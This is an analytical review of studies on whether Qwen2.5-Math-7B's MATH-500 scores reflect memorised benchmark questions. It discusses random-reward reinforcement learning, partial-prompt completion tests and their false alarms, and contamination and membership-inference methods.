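In 2025, researchers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba language model for mathematics, scored much higher on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, which do not depend on whether an answer is right. MATH-500 is a benchmark of 500 problems from the MATH test set. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that the model had seen the problems in pretraining and that the random rewards merely helped it recall the answers. Alibaba has not published the training data, so the evidence has to come from testing the model.

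### The partial-prompt test

Wu and colleagues cut each question off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and had the model continue the text with greedy decoding. They compared the continuation with the missing part of the question, not with the answer or the worked solution. They left out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as a user's request, so that the model would simply continue the text.

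In their example, the prompt is the first 40% of a MATH-500 question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect n-th power?", which is exactly how the question ends. It then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B completed the same prompt as a different question, about divisors. Nothing in the prompt suggests 2^24, so Qwen is very unlikely to have matched the question by accident. Exact completions were uncommon for Qwen2.5-7B, however, at only 8.2% of the questions at this prompt length.

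The table shows the share of exact matches, followed by the average ROUGE-L. AIME is an annual American competition with 30 problems in each set. The LiveMathBench version used here has 100 problems and dates from May 2025.

| Model | Benchmark | 80% of question | 60% of question | 40% of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8% / 0.81 | 54.6% / 0.78 | 39.2% / 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% / 0.74 | 20.0% / 0.55 | 16.7% / 0.58 |
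| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7% / 0.55 | 0% / 0.35 | 0% / 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% / 0.43 | 0% / 0.33 | 0% / 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.2% / 0.66 | 21.2% / 0.61 | 8.2% / 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 17.8% / 0.48 | 3.8% / 0.41 | 0.6% / 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% / 0.47 | 0% / 0.33 | 0% / 0.25 |

Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed about 14 times as many MATH-500 questions exactly as Llama did. Llama's training data may also have included some of these questions, which would make its 3.8% rate too high for a clean baseline. On AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer than the Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the 130 questions. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, which would put the likelihood ratio at 24 or more if the newer questions are as easy to guess as those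 in MATH-500.

The results for the 80% prompts are weaker evidence because both models exactly completed some AIME 2025 questions from prompts of that length. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) also reports false alarms at 80% but none at 40% or 60%.

ROUGE-L separates the benchmarks less clearly than exact match. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.35 on AIME 2025 without completing any question, and Llama scored 0.41 on MATH-500. Mathematical questions share many words and phrases, so a score of 0.78 should be compared with a baseline of about 0.3 to 0.4, not with zero.

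The later Qwen3 models gave similar results. Given 60% of each question, the base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters exactly completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions. The versions Alibaba trained further as assistants completed only 5.2%, 5.8% and 7.4%.

### Correct answers to incomplete questions

Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy, separately from overlap, by letting the models continue freely from each partial question and checking whether the continuation contained the correct final answer. The AMC set has 83 problems from another American competition.

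| Model | Benchmark | Whole question | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 72.2% | 63.8% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC | 53.0% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
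| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH-500 | 43.6% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 7.4% |

The paper contrasts Qwen's 53.6% on incomplete MATH-500 questions with the base Llama model's 2.4%. But that Llama model answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly, so little can be inferred from its failure on the incomplete ones. The Instruct version of Llama is a better comparison. Given 60% of each question, it kept about a third of its score on the complete questions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

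Three claims about Qwen2.5 are easy to confuse: that its training data included the MATH-500 questions, that its training data included the solutions, and that its score comes from recall.

The exact completions are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on many of the questions. They do not show whether the questions came from a copy of the benchmark or from other websites, many of which also carry competition problems.

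There is much less evidence that Qwen2.5 saw the solutions. A model that has memorised only a question can complete it and then solve it, as Qwen2.5-7B may have done in the example. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 questions exactly from the 80% prompts but answered only 4 correctly, so it could often reproduce a question without being able to answer it. Wu and colleagues noticed that some correct responses contained coherent reasoning and valid Python code, and suggest that the training data included worked solutions. But a model trained on a lot of mathematics also writes this way about new problems. The overlap scores above cover only the questions. A direct test would compare Qwen's solutions with those published in MATH.

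The best evidence that the score comes from recall is how little some scores fell when most of the question was missing. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 44 of 83 problems correctly from the whole question and 36 from the first 40%. On AIME 2024, it answered 4 of 30 correctly at every prompt length tested. On MATH-500, its score with 40% of the question was 57% of its full score. It must have recalled something in most of these cases, but if it recalled only the question, it still had to solve the problem. The results don't show how much lower the model's MATH-500 score would be if it had never seen the benchmark.

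Comparing old and new problems of similar difficulty would help answer this. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams come closest to such a comparison. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 problems from 2024 and 5 from 2025, which suggests no advantage from contamination. But averaged over 16 samples per problem at temperature 0.7, its accuracy was 18.3% for 2024 and 6.9% for 2025. With only 30 problems a year, some of this gap could come from differences between the two exams.

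### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model answers each question several times, earning a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training then raises the probability of answers that earned more than the group's average. Shao and colleagues started the dispute by assigning the rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that this raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama improved little or got worse, as did OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

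Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Rewarding common wrong answers also raised Qwen's score.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 without the chat template but only 50.6% with it. This 21.6-point difference is almost the same as the gain Shao and colleagues reported from training with random rewards, although their prompts may have been different. Much of that gain may have come from the model learning to do as well with the template as it already did without it. Wu and colleagues regard this as a sign of recall, but it doesn't explain how the model reached 72.2% before the training.

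Random rewards can affect a model even though they are as likely to favour a wrong answer as a right one. Wu and colleagues, following Shao and colleagues, attribute this effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before the rule takes effect. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore limit decreases in this token's probability but not increases, so the probability drifts upwards on average.

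On this account, random rewards reinforce whatever the model is already likely to output. Wu and colleagues argue that on MATH-500 these likely outputs are memorised answers. But the mechanism depends only on a token's probability, so it would also reinforce answers the model gives confidently because it can solve the problem.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the mechanism. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards, though it makes outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They argue that random rewards harm an accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help and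 sometimes lowered scores.

### New problems from RandomCalculation

To test random rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program called RandomCalculation that generates new arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They generated 1,000 problems of each length.

The answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592 for one five-step problem. A model would hardly ever get these exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit. For an output a and a correct answer b, the reward is

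1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998 and an answer of 8600 earns about 0.499.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step or 700 ten-step problems and tested it on the remaining 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 samples from the original model. With random rewards, or rewards for wrong answers, the gains were small and unstable on five-step problems and mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. When the researchers inverted the rewards, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

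Wu and colleagues conclude that mathematical ability cannot explain the gains on MATH-500, because a capable model should then also benefit from random rewards on new problems. This does not quite follow, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. MATH-500 problems have short, exact answers and the model usually solves them, whereas RandomCalculation's ten-step expressions require long decimal calculations, at which the model is much less reliable. They give 0.5 as a typical token probability on the ten-step problems, and their own account of clipping implies that random rewards should have little effect at that probability, whether or not the model has seen the problem. New competition problems that the model solves about 70% of the time would be a better control.

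### Similarity before and after training

Wu and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to compare the model's responses before and after reinforcement learning.

| Rewards | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation, 5 steps | RandomCalculation, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Common wrong answers | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

They interpret the higher scores on MATH-500 as further evidence of contamination. But these scores, like CDD, measure the model's outputs against each other rather than against any published text, so a model can score high just by answering consistently.

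The two benchmarks also call for different kinds of text. Solutions to competition problems contain stock phrases and repeat parts of the question. Solutions to RandomCalculation problems consist largely of numbers, and if one intermediate result changes, the later ones usually change too. So ROUGE-L would probably be lower on RandomCalculation even if the model had never seen MATH-500. Measuring ROUGE-L on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench would have been more informative.

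On MATH-500, responses changed less under random rewards than under correct ones. Wu and colleagues argue that this is because random rewards trigger recall, while correct rewards lead the model to new lines of reasoning. However, the same pattern appears on RandomCalculation, where the model has nothing to recall. On its ten-step problems, the difference is slightly larger than on MATH-500 (0.058 compared with 0.046). A simpler explanation is that correct rewards teach the model more and so change its responses more.

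The researchers also found that token probabilities shifted less on MATH-500, and that the numbers in its answers had high probabilities both before and after training. The model's confidence alone could explain both results.

### Gains on tasks without signs of contamination

In *Mirage or Method?*, a separate group (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) argues that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measure how good the model is with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

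Their main evidence comes from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. They applied the partial-prompt test to its Operation category, where Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B completed no question exactly at any prompt length, and ROUGE-L was between 0.16 and 0.25. These results give no reason to think that the models had seen the problems, though they do not rule it out. On MATH-500, by contrast, the group found the same signs of contamination in Qwen2.5-7B as the earlier study had.

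The table shows accuracy before training and after training with different rewards. "Format" rewards the model only for presenting its answer in the required form. BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

| Model | Task | Before | Correct | Random | Wrong answers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
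| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation and raised Llama's, though they lowered Llama's score on MATH-500. This is good evidence that a model can gain from random rewards without contamination. The models trained on a separate set of logic puzzles, so they were not rewarded for answers to the test questions.

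The format rewards suggest that some of these gains have little to do with reasoning. They account for 14.5 of the 16.7 points that Qwen gained from random rewards on MATH-500 and 8.4 of the 8.8 that Llama gained on Operation, but only 10.0 of the 26.4 that Qwen gained on Operation. The prompt format also seems to lower the MATH-500 score before training, since Wu and colleagues measured 40.0% for the same model with the chat template and 67.6% without it.

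Ability does not predict the gains perfectly. Qwen started with a higher score on BBH than on Operation, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. *Mirage or Method?* classifies BBH as a task on which both models are weak, but the explanation depends on measuring ability by pass@k rather than ordinary accuracy.

The paper also weakens Shao and colleagues' original explanation that random rewards encourage Qwen to reason by writing code. Qwen did use slightly more code on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, but Llama improved on Operation without using any.

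These results undermine the argument that gains from random rewards are evidence of contamination. They do not affect the partial-prompt results, which are separate evidence that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 questions.

### Evidence of recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) defend the memory explanation with measurements of the model's internals. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with incorrect rewards. They called questions "leaked" if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, and "stable" if it got them right both times.

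They repeated the partial-prompt test on both versions of the model. ROUGE-L and the share of correct completions rose after training for the "leaked" MATH-500 questions, but they found no clear rise on LiveMathBench. This test is more relevant to recall than Wu and colleagues' similarity scores because it compares the output with a reference rather than with the model's earlier output.

Yan and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower for text that the model predicts well. During training, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. The researchers conclude that Qwen was learning a shortcut from the question to a stored answer. The results fit this explanation, but perplexity on the answers could also have fallen because Qwen had learned the expected format or become better at the problems.

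Several measurements suggested that recall begins in layers 18 to 20 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers. In the most direct experiments, the researchers replaced part of these layers with the weights from before the training. Accuracy on "leaked" questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath, an older set of math problems, while accuracy on "stable" questions hardly changed.

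The main weakness is that "leaked" is defined by how the model's answers changed, not by what was in its training data. In the layer experiment, the original model answered 78% of the "leaked" MATH-500 questions correctly, although the researchers had chosen them because it got them wrong. Many of these questions were probably borderline, and the model sometimes solved them before training. Its answers to them may be more sensitive to changes in the network because it is less confident in those answers.

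MinervaMath is also a questionable example of contamination. In Wu and colleagues' partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath questions when given the first 60% of each question, and none when given the first 40%. If layers 18 to 20 matter even more on this benchmark than on MATH-500, their role may not be specific to memorised questions.

A further test answers part of this objection. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of layer 19 to recognise "leaked" questions, and weakened 50 neurons in that layer whenever the classifier flagged a question. It flagged 79 of 128 "leaked" MATH-500 questions, and accuracy on the 128 fell from 100% to 85%, a loss of 19 answers. It flagged none of the 130 questions in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. The classifier therefore detects something common in these MATH-500 questions and absent from the newer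 ones. This could be memorised content or a difference in difficulty or style, since both newer benchmarks are much harder for the model. Testing the classifier on newer problems about as hard as those in MATH-500 would help to separate these explanations.

After the intervention, 109 of the 128 answers remained correct. Yan and colleagues believe that other parts of the network also store memorised answers. Even if the classifier does detect recall, the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the model solved most of the problems.

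### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses random rewards to study what a model could learn to do, beyond what its current score shows. Each reward is a coin toss, so any improvement must come from the model's existing abilities and the information in the prompts.

They trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. The table shows average gains in percentage points after 500 training steps. Mid-training is a later stage of training on selected, more task-focused data.

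| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

At an early pretraining checkpoint, neither kind of reward raised accuracy by more than about half a point. Because the problems were generated, the model is very unlikely to have memorised their questions and answers, so the gain in mid-training is further evidence that random rewards can work without contamination.

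The gain is unreliable, however. At the early mid-training checkpoint, it came from four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. A single run with random rewards could therefore be misleading about a model.

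In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and a later one from early mid-training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 respectively. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that accurate models have fewer wrong answers to reward, cannot account for these differences between the checkpoints, because both were trained on the same answers.

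The researchers then replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real arithmetic problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no question whose answer the model could have recalled, so the instruction alone must have been enough to bring out useful behaviour in some runs. The researchers report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They acknowledge that the models may only have learned to produce correct answers more consistently.

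The training prompts matter for Qwen2.5-Math-7B too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained it with random rewards on either 100 maths problems or 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations. According to Mao and colleagues, the model improved with the maths problems, but with the varied prompts it gained little on MATH and got worse on AMC. This could be because maths prompts give the model practice in answering maths questions, or because only maths prompts strengthen its recall of memorised answers. To distinguish the two, researchers could repeat the experiment and compare the gains on MATH-500 questions that the original model can complete from 40% of the text and on equally difficult ones that it cannot.

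## False alarms and misses in the partial-prompt test

Wu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-7B's exact completions of MATH-500 questions as evidence that the model had seen the questions in training. But a model can also complete a question because the ending is easy to guess, and it can fail to complete one it has seen. Anand looked for both kinds of error.

### False alarms on new problems

The study covers seven open models from four families: two Qwen2.5 Instruct models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models. Following Wu and colleagues' procedure, Anand cut each question after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words and compared the greedy continuation with the missing text. A continuation is an exact match if it begins with the missing text. For ROUGE-L, Anand shortened the continuation to the length of the missing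 text and flagged the question if the score was at least 0.75.

To measure false alarms, Anand ran the same test on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models. The 2025 problems are newer than the Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill models, but they could be in the training data of the Qwen3 models and Olmo 3.

The table shows the results for prompts containing 60% of each question. The last two columns cover only the MATH-500 questions with at most 8 or at least 25 words missing.

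| Model | MATH-500, exact | MATH-500, ROUGE-L flag | AIME, ROUGE-L flag | 8 words or fewer | 25 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 4.4% | 14.6% | 3.3% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.8% | 22.6% | 6.7% | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 1.2% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 0% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 0% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
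| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 3.0% | 9.4% | 0% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 2.2% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 11.8% | 0% |

No model completed an AIME problem exactly from 40% or 60% of the text. At 80%, 8.6% of the 420 model-problem pairs produced exact matches, and ROUGE-L flagged 13.1%. Some of these could reflect exposure to AIME 2025, but on AIME 2026 alone the exact-match rate was still 6.2%, and every model had at least one false alarm.

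When Olmo 3 or Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is given the first 80% of a question, an exact match to the rest is weak evidence of memorisation. Olmo 3 completed 11.0% of MATH-500 questions and 11.7% of AIME problems, so its likelihood ratio is slightly below 1. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct completed 25.4% and 13.3%, a ratio of only 1.9.

False alarms may still happen at 60%, even though the test found no exact matches there. For a single model, 0 matches in 60 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.9%. Anand's pooled interval has an upper limit of 0.9%, but it comes from counting the same 60 problems seven times. AIME problems are also usually longer than MATH-500 questions, so the same cut leaves more text to complete. Exact matches by chance could therefore be more common on short MATH-500 questions.

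### Why short endings are easy to complete

Wu and colleagues' MATH-500 example shows the effect of the cut. The question "For how many positive integers n > 1 is it true that 2^24 is ..." has 16 words if each formula counts as one.

An 80% prompt ends at "2^24 is a", and the model has to supply "perfect n-th power?" The prompt has introduced n but not yet used it, and the question is about a power of 2, so a model familiar with such questions could supply those three words without having seen this question.

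A 40% prompt ends at "is" and leaves nine words, including the unpredictable 2^24, so an exact completion is much better evidence of exposure. The ROUGE-L rule is less strict. A model that wrote 2^30 instead of 2^24 but got the other eight words right would score 8/9, or 0.89, and the rule would flag the question even though the model got the one hard-to-guess word wrong.

Longer endings are harder to guess, even when they contain no surprising number. If a model that never saw a question ranks the right next word first 80% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete a 3-word ending correctly 51% of the time, an 8-word ending 17% of the time and a 25-word ending 0.4% of the time.

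Short endings are common in MATH-500. After a 60% cut, 36% of its questions have at most 8 words left, and after an 80% cut, 73% do. At 60%, these short endings accounted for 49% to 73% of each model's ROUGE-L flags.

Longer endings are flagged less often, but this does not by itself prove that the flags on short endings are false, because a model reciting from memory is also more likely to make a mistake in a longer text. However, when the prompt is a fixed percentage of each question, questions with longer endings also have longer prompts, and Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts elicit more memorised text. If most of the flags came from recall, the extra context should have offset some of the fall.

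An ending can be predictable because many questions share it or because it follows from the particular question. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which can be all that remains when the question is cut at the 80% mark. MATH questions also use stock phrases, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", which occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data.

Anand tested how much stock phrases matter by comparing each continuation with the missing endings of other questions of similar length. If a continuation resembles those endings as closely as it resembles the ending of its own question, shared style can explain the overlap. Anand had predicted that this check would remove at least 30% of the 384 flags at 60%, but it removed only 21%.

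Anand concludes that most false flags on short endings occur because the particular question makes its ending predictable. The check alone cannot establish this, because a recalled ending would also resemble its own question more than it resembles other questions. Giving the same questions to other models provides better evidence.

### The remaining evidence about Qwen2.5

Anand recommends testing only questions with at least 15 words missing. At a 60% cut, 160 MATH-500 questions meet this condition. According to the published counts, ROUGE-L flagged 12.5% of them for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and 6.9% for the 1.5B version, compared with 0.6% to 3.1% for the other five models. The larger Qwen2.5 model's rate is 5 times Olmo 3's on these questions, compared with 2.7 times on questions with at most 8 words missing. Excluding short endings lowers the rates but makes the difference between the models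 clearer.

Anand also used models from the other families as a baseline. A flag counts as specific to a model only if the median ROUGE-L of these other models is below 0.5 on the same question. If most of them can also complete the question, its ending is probably predictable.

| Model | Specific flags, 40% prompt | 60% prompt | 80% prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
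| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 3.6% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the rate of all ROUGE-L flags rises from 13.0% with 40% prompts to 35.8% with 80% prompts, while the rate of specific flags hardly changes. One would expect this if the additional flags came mostly from predictable endings.

The baseline could cause both misses and false alarms. Four of the five comparison models for Qwen2.5 are Qwen3 models or descendants of Qwen2.5-Math, so they may have been trained on the same questions. Discarding questions that several of them complete could therefore remove genuine cases of recall. But three of the five have 4 billion parameters or fewer, so Qwen2.5 7B could complete some endings that they miss only because it predicts text better. Unrelated models of similar size would be a better control.

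The evidence that Qwen2.5 saw MATH-500 questions still holds after these checks. Wu and colleagues' main result came from exact matches on prompts containing the first 60% of each question, where Anand found no false alarms. The length of the missing text also cannot explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed far more questions than Llama, because both models received the same prompts.

Length matters more for comparisons between benchmarks. Anand found few flags on MinervaMath (0.4% to 3.3% at 60%), but its median question was missing 22 words, compared with 11 for MATH-500. Question length could therefore explain some of the difference in flag rates between an old benchmark and a new one.

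### Questions the test misses

Results for the R1-Distill models suggest that later training can hide exposure. R1-Distill 7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed over half of the MATH-500 questions exactly at 60%, but the distilled model completed only 2.6%. Distillation did not change the base model's training data, so a low completion rate in the distilled model is weak evidence that the questions were absent from that data.

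Fine-tuning may have erased the stored questions, or it may only have made the model less likely to continue a raw prompt word for word. Wu and colleagues found a similar drop between Qwen3 base models and the versions Alibaba trained further as assistants. Anand points out that a distilled model might still score higher because of contamination even after losing verbatim recall, but did not test this.

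*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the completion test had an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on deliberately contaminated models after further reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3 allows another check because its training data is public. Its developers removed benchmark questions from the later training stages but not from pretraining. No searchable index of Olmo 3's full data existed, so Anand searched the data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 question. Of the 346 questions for which this was possible, 183 had a match. Only 28 had a match in DCLM-Baseline, the general web text, so most copies were in mathematical data of the kind that Olmo 3's developers later cleaned.

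ROUGE-L flagged 1 of the 28 questions found in the web text (4%) and 16 of the 163 found in neither corpus (10%). If Olmo 3's flags came from recall, the first group should have had the higher rate. Its rate was lower, though the difference is small enough to be chance, so the result provides no evidence that a flag identifies a question Olmo 3 saw.

It is weaker evidence of misses, because OLMo 2's data is only a stand-in for Olmo 3's. Still, misses would not be surprising, because the 183 questions occurred a median of three times, and Carlini and colleagues found that models seldom reproduce text with so few copies.

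Fu and colleagues tested the idea behind completion more directly by giving models the correct text and measuring how many of its tokens ranked among the model's top five predictions. On four pretraining collections, this measure separated seen from unseen text with an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.53. Pretraining on a text often leaves too little trace for token rankings to reveal.

### Prompts with and without the dataset's name

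Before the Qwen2.5 dispute, Golchin and Surdeanu proposed using the model itself as the baseline. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 0 on seven datasets. They drew ten random items from the training split and ten from the test or validation split of each dataset, for 14 splits in total.

For each item, the prompts with and without the dataset's name contained the same opening text and, where the dataset had one, the same label. The prompt with the name also asked for an exact match. The researchers compared two decision rules:

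1. The first rule flags a split if naming the dataset significantly raises overlap (p ≤ 0.05, from resampling the ten items 10,000 times). They measured overlap with ROUGE-L and with BLEURT, a learned score that also reflects meaning.
2. The second rule uses only the prompt with the name. GPT-4 compares each output with its reference, and the split is flagged if there is at least one exact match or two near-exact ones.

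Naming the dataset raised GPT-4's average ROUGE-L from 0.16 to 0.37 on the test split of AG News, a collection of news items, but only from 0.15 to 0.16 on the Yelp reviews test split. The next table shows how often each rule agreed with two human experts.

| Decision rule | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in ROUGE-L | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Difference in BLEURT | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
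| Matches judged by GPT-4 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The experts did not know what was in the training data. They read the outputs and applied the same criterion of one exact or two near-exact matches. The high agreement for the second rule therefore shows that GPT-4 recognises matching texts about as well as people do, but not that it detects contamination accurately.

Both prompts contain the opening text and label, so comparing them controls for what those give away, but not for what the dataset's name reveals about style, format and length. This may explain the poor result for ROUGE-L on GPT-3.5. In six of its seven disagreements with the experts, ROUGE-L flagged a split in which the experts had found too few matches. For instance, an increase from 0.11 to 0.14 was enough to flag the Yelp test split.

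The second rule has no baseline, so it also counts predictable endings. In one item, the opening sentence gives Kal-el as the name of both Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman. The reference is "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el", and GPT-4 wrote "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el". The experts and GPT-4 rated this a near-exact match, but a model could easily write it from the opening sentence alone. Testing more items also makes a chance match more likely. If a clean model completes 2% of items exactly, a sample of ten will include at least one exact match 18% of the time.

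Golchin and Surdeanu tested the method on known contamination. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 training items from each of three datasets in turn, and each time the resulting model reproduced at least one item exactly. But they had included the dataset's name with every item. Fu and colleagues note that the method can miss a leak if training did not preserve the link between a dataset's name and its contents, as could happen when someone copies a question onto another website.

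Later studies had less success with this approach. *PaCoST* (2024) reports many false alarms on uncontaminated models, and in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) an adapted version failed to identify the contaminated models. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) compared five contamination tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and the tests gave such different results that they could not all have been right.

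### Many samples from closed models

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses repeated sampling and needs only generated text. The N-Gram Coverage Attack prompts the model with the first half of a passage, samples 50 or 100 continuations at temperature 1, compares each with the real second half, and uses the highest score.

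Their main score, coverage, is the share of the reference's words that fall in runs also found in the output, counting only runs of at least a chosen length. For the reference "The train leaves the station at noon and travels north" and the output "The train leaves the old station at noon and then heads south", two runs of four words match. Coverage is 8/10 if the minimum is four words and 0 if it is five.

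The next table shows the AUC for coverage on OpenAI models. The training data is secret, so the researchers assumed from publication dates which passages it included.

| Test set | Presumed seen | Presumed unseen | GPT-3.5 (three versions) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Famous books | Books published after 2023 | 0.84–0.91 | – | – |
| WikiMIA-24 | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Articles from after March 2024 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
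| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Article summaries from before 2017 | Later versions of the same summaries | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The high scores may depend little on whether a model saw a particular passage. Many other pages describe the facts in an article from before 2017, while an article from 2024 may cover events absent from the model's training data. The model would match the older article better even if its training data did not include that article. On the Hard set, which reduces this problem by comparing versions of the same summary, most of GPT-4 Turbo's and GPT-4o's advantage disappears.

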